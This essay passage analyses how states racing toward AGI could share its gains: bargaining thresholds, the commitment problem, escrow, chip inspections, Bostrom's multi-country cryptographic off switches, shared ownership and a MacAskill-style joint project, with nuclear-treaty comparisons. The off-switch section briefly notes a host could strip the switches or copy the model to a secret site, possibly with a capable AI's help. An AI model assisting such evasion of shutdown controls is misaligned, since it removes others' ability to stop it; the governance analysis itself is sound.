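A leader that is more than about 81% sure of winning refuses the 80/20 deal. It might still agree to a smaller share for the loser, but the share it would accept shrinks rapidly as its confidence grows. The best time to negotiate is therefore while the outcome is still uncertain. Uneven terms could help later on. For example, a leader with a 90% chance of winning might promise the follower 5% if it wins, in return for half of everything if it loses. Both states would be better off than without a deal.

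Each state's beliefs about its chances of winning matter more than the true odds. If both states think they have an 85% chance, both will refuse the 80/20 deal, though at least one must be overconfident. Secret progress makes overconfidence more likely, so exchanging some information about capabilities could make a deal easier to reach. But that information might also convince the leading state that it is too far ahead to need a deal.

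The bargain also depends on what the governments want. If a state values its share linearly, so that twice the share is twice as good, it does not benefit from the 80/20 deal at even odds. It gets 80% half the time and 20% the other half, an average of 50%, the same as without a deal. A state that wants primacy might value having everything more than twice as much as having half. If it values each share at the square of that share, the deal cuts its expected value from 0.50 to 0.34.

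States are more likely to agree to share medicine and income than power, because a country that is already very rich gains little from more consumer goods but may care a great deal about staying ahead of its rival. Respect for sovereignty should also be fairly easy to promise, since it matters a lot to the loser and a winner with no plans for conquest gives up very little.

The deal would also reduce the winner's prize, W. If losing would otherwise be worth nothing, the 80/20 split lowers W from 1 to 0.5, and a 73/27 split would bring it just below the threshold of 0.4 at which the two-state race becomes a trust dilemma. The US and China have not yet discussed shares in their 2026 dialogue.

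### The commitment problem

The commitment problem is that the winner, once it has won, can raise its own value from 0.89 to 1 by keeping the 20% it promised the loser. The loser may have slowed down or given up its own project because it believed the promise, and it cannot rerun the race.

A state can benefit from a sharing agreement even if it doubts that its rival would pay. When the two states are equally likely to win, a state that would keep its own promise should accept the 80/20 deal if it sees at least a 24% chance that its rival would pay. A state with a 70% chance of winning needs to see at least a 55% chance, because it gives up more and is less likely to need the payment. But signing an agreement, like any other promise to share, is poor evidence that a government will pay.

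A winner that breaks its promise gains about 0.11 in value, so it should keep the promise if it would lose more than this on average by cheating. Suppose the other countries could try to shut down its data centres, and success would destroy half the value of everything it had won. A 21% chance of success would be about enough to make the winner keep its promise.

If superintelligence let the winner defeat any attempt at punishment, other states could not enforce an agreement to share the gains. They would have to trust the winner to keep its promise, unless the agreement gave them something the winner could not take back.

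### Starting payments early

A leading state could make its promise more believable by starting to pay now. The recipient would keep what it had already received, and a record of payments would be better evidence than a statement of intent. The two sides could also exchange concessions in small steps, with China, for example, limiting its largest training runs a little more each year as American payments arrived. Either side could stop at any time, but the other would lose only what it had conceded in the latest step.

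This plan is weakest at its last step, because the leader controls the future payments. If most of the gains come after the leader builds superintelligence, it can pay faithfully for ten years, then stop and still avoid paying nearly all of what it promised. Its record of paying while AI income is small is therefore weak evidence of what it would do when that income is enormous.

The leader could also deposit money or other assets in a third country, which would hand them over to the other parties if the leader broke the agreement. Western governments showed that such a threat can be carried out when they froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia could not get them back. But Russia kept fighting in Ukraine, and a leader with tens of trillions of dollars in new income might also accept the loss. The deposit would have to grow with the leader's gains, and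 the third country would have to resist pressure to return it.

### Checking whether the winner keeps its word

A recipient can easily see whether money has arrived, but checking that the amount is right is harder, because the leader could hide profits in other companies. If the agreement promises access to the best AI, the recipient also has to know whether the leader is keeping a better model secret.

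*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check each other's AI projects. It explicitly leaves out benefit sharing, but some of its methods would help with it. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could report their location by timing signals exchanged with servers around the world. A data centre could also record what its chips do, and inspectors could check those records by repeating some of the work.

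These checks could limit how much computing power a leader had left over for a secret project. Secure hardware might also let a recipient confirm that the model it tests is the same one the leader uses, without seeing the model. Neither measure would completely rule out a secret model, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs and a government could spread the training over many small sites.

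Most of these methods need years of research before use, though physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. The inspectors would control the information, but the leader could limit their access or expel them. Inspections also provide no way to punish a state that cheats. They are most useful early on, when a state that catches its rival cheating can still resume racing.

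Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. If the winner's own AI refused to help it break a promise to share the gains, the promise would be much stronger. But the other countries would have to make sure that the AI's operators could not retrain or replace it.

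### Giving other countries an off switch

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a way for several countries to share the power to shut down data centres. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages, and the data centres would keep running only while they received enough of them. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down.

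This is a milder threat than sabotage because it doesn't require a missile strike. The key holders would share control as long as the switches worked. But the host country has soldiers and engineers at the site, so it could remove the switches or copy the model to a secret data centre without them. A very capable AI might help it do either. The other countries would need inspections to detect this and enough time to react.

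Even if the switch worked well, key holders could use it to demand more than the agreement promised them, or shut down the AI because of a false alarm. A shutdown would also hurt their own countries if hospitals and power grids there relied on the AI, so the host might doubt that they would ever use their keys.

### Shares in the winning company

Bostrom's main proposal, Open Global Investment, is to let the whole world invest in the companies that build AGI. Foreign citizens and governments could buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20% of a company. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell.

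Investors would own shares before anyone knew which company would win, and could spread their money over all the likely winners. China and the United States could each own 20% of the other's leading companies. If only profits were at stake, this would come close to the 80/20 bargain without the winner having to decide again to share. Bostrom also expects rich and influential shareholders in the host country to defend everyone's property rights, since a government that seized foreigners' shares might seize theirs next.

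Foreigners can own a large part of an AI company and still have little control over it. Bostrom suggests giving some shares one vote each and others 1,000. If a company had 990 one-vote shares and 10 of the 1,000-vote shares, and paid the same dividend on all of them, a country with 200 one-vote shares would receive 20% of the dividends but have less than 2% of the votes. The host government could also stop the company from selling its best AI abroad.

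Dividends would not protect a rival such as China if the United States had far better military AI and refused to sell it. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects, though perhaps with less urgency. He suggests putting some of the company's data centres and intellectual property in other countries, which could seize them if the country hosting the company took their shares. This would help most if the company could not quickly replace what it lost.

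Poor countries would also struggle to pay for the shares. If an AI company were worth $1 trillion, 0.1% of it would cost $1 billion, close to a tenth of Malawi's annual output. Bostrom hopes that charities and international organisations would buy shares on behalf of the poor. He also compares his plan with an AGI project owned by the American government for the equal benefit of all its citizens. On the Gini scale, where 0 is complete equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts the national project at 0.96 and world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. By that measure his plan is more equal than the national project, but still far more unequal than incomes are in any country.

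Open Global Investment is the easiest of these plans to start, because it uses existing laws and stock markets. Bostrom noted in 2025 that foreigners could already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Meta. It is a reasonable way to spread income if the host government still respects property rights after its companies have won the AI race.

### A jointly owned AGI project

Several governments could instead build AGI together. William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan for this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he calls it tentative and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. He bases it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a satellite communications network. Members' votes in Intelsat depended largely on how much they had invested and how much they used the network.

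The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban all other frontier training in their own countries. China could join later.

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
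| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it agreed not to train frontier models. In return, it would receive part of the 10%, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half according to population. Countries that refused to agree would be shut out of trade in AI.

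If the project made a profit of $5 trillion and paid it all out, countries in good standing would together receive $500 billion, almost the same as under the Windfall Clause. With 190 such countries and eight billion people, Malawi would get about $90 per person and India about $32. Small countries receive more per person because half of the money is split equally among countries, regardless of population.

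Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any decision but could not make major ones without at least five other founders. Half of the data centres would be abroad, and every founder would have access to off switches. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model, and nobody could use it without the consent of two thirds of the founders.

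MacAskill thinks the United States might accept these limits in return for money, talented staff and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. But this leverage would weaken once AGI could help the United States make the equipment itself. The plan could then fail if the American government took over the data centres on its territory and recovered the complete model before the others could stop it. It could also fail through slow decisions or theft, since more countries would be involved.

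The draft treaty is also weak because it sets up only interim arrangements. Members would agree on permanent ones up to five years after building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then, the United States might know that it no longer needed its partners. Members would do better to settle the most important shares and votes before the project began.

Even if everything worked, the project would deliberately create a monopoly. It would greatly reduce the risk that one government controlled superintelligence, but a coalition would control it instead, and most people would live outside that coalition. China would also have to choose between joining a project that its rival largely controlled and racing against it.

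### The bargain over nuclear technology

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries trade restraint for technology. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they can get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Dennis and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical help to its members as a precedent for training people in AI.

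About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that a bargain like this can attract almost every country. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, because many countries also felt safe under American or Soviet protection, and bombs are difficult to build.

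The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows how hard it is to make the strongest states keep their promises. More than half a century after it took effect, the five states it recognises as nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons, and the other members have no way to force them to disarm. Other states would have similar trouble holding an AI leader to a promise to share its gains after winning. The treaty works better against weaker states, though not perfectly. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

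Sharing peaceful nuclear technology carried risks. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. This is a good reason to share the gains from AI as finished medicines or money before sharing the means to train powerful AI.

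AI differs from nuclear power in several ways that matter for a treaty. Power stations run on uranium that must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can weigh and seal it. The same general AI model can design a medicine or help with a cyberattack, and anyone who steals it can copy it in minutes. Advanced chips are more like uranium because they are physical objects that few factories can make, so an AI treaty would probably have to focus on them.

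Countries could also manage without nuclear power by burning coal or gas, but they might have no substitute for AI that did most of the world's work. Sharing AI would therefore be a much stronger incentive to join a treaty than sharing nuclear power, and the threat of being cut off would give the leader much more power over the members.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an AI agreement would differ most in who has to show restraint. The treaty let five states keep their weapons, and the most powerful of them could deter one another. An AI agreement on the same model might persuade countries with no prospect of leading in AI to give up frontier training in return for benefits. It would not suit the United States and China, because neither would agree to go without frontier AI. Any deal between them to share the gains would have to leave the loser with some means of forcing the winner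 to comply.
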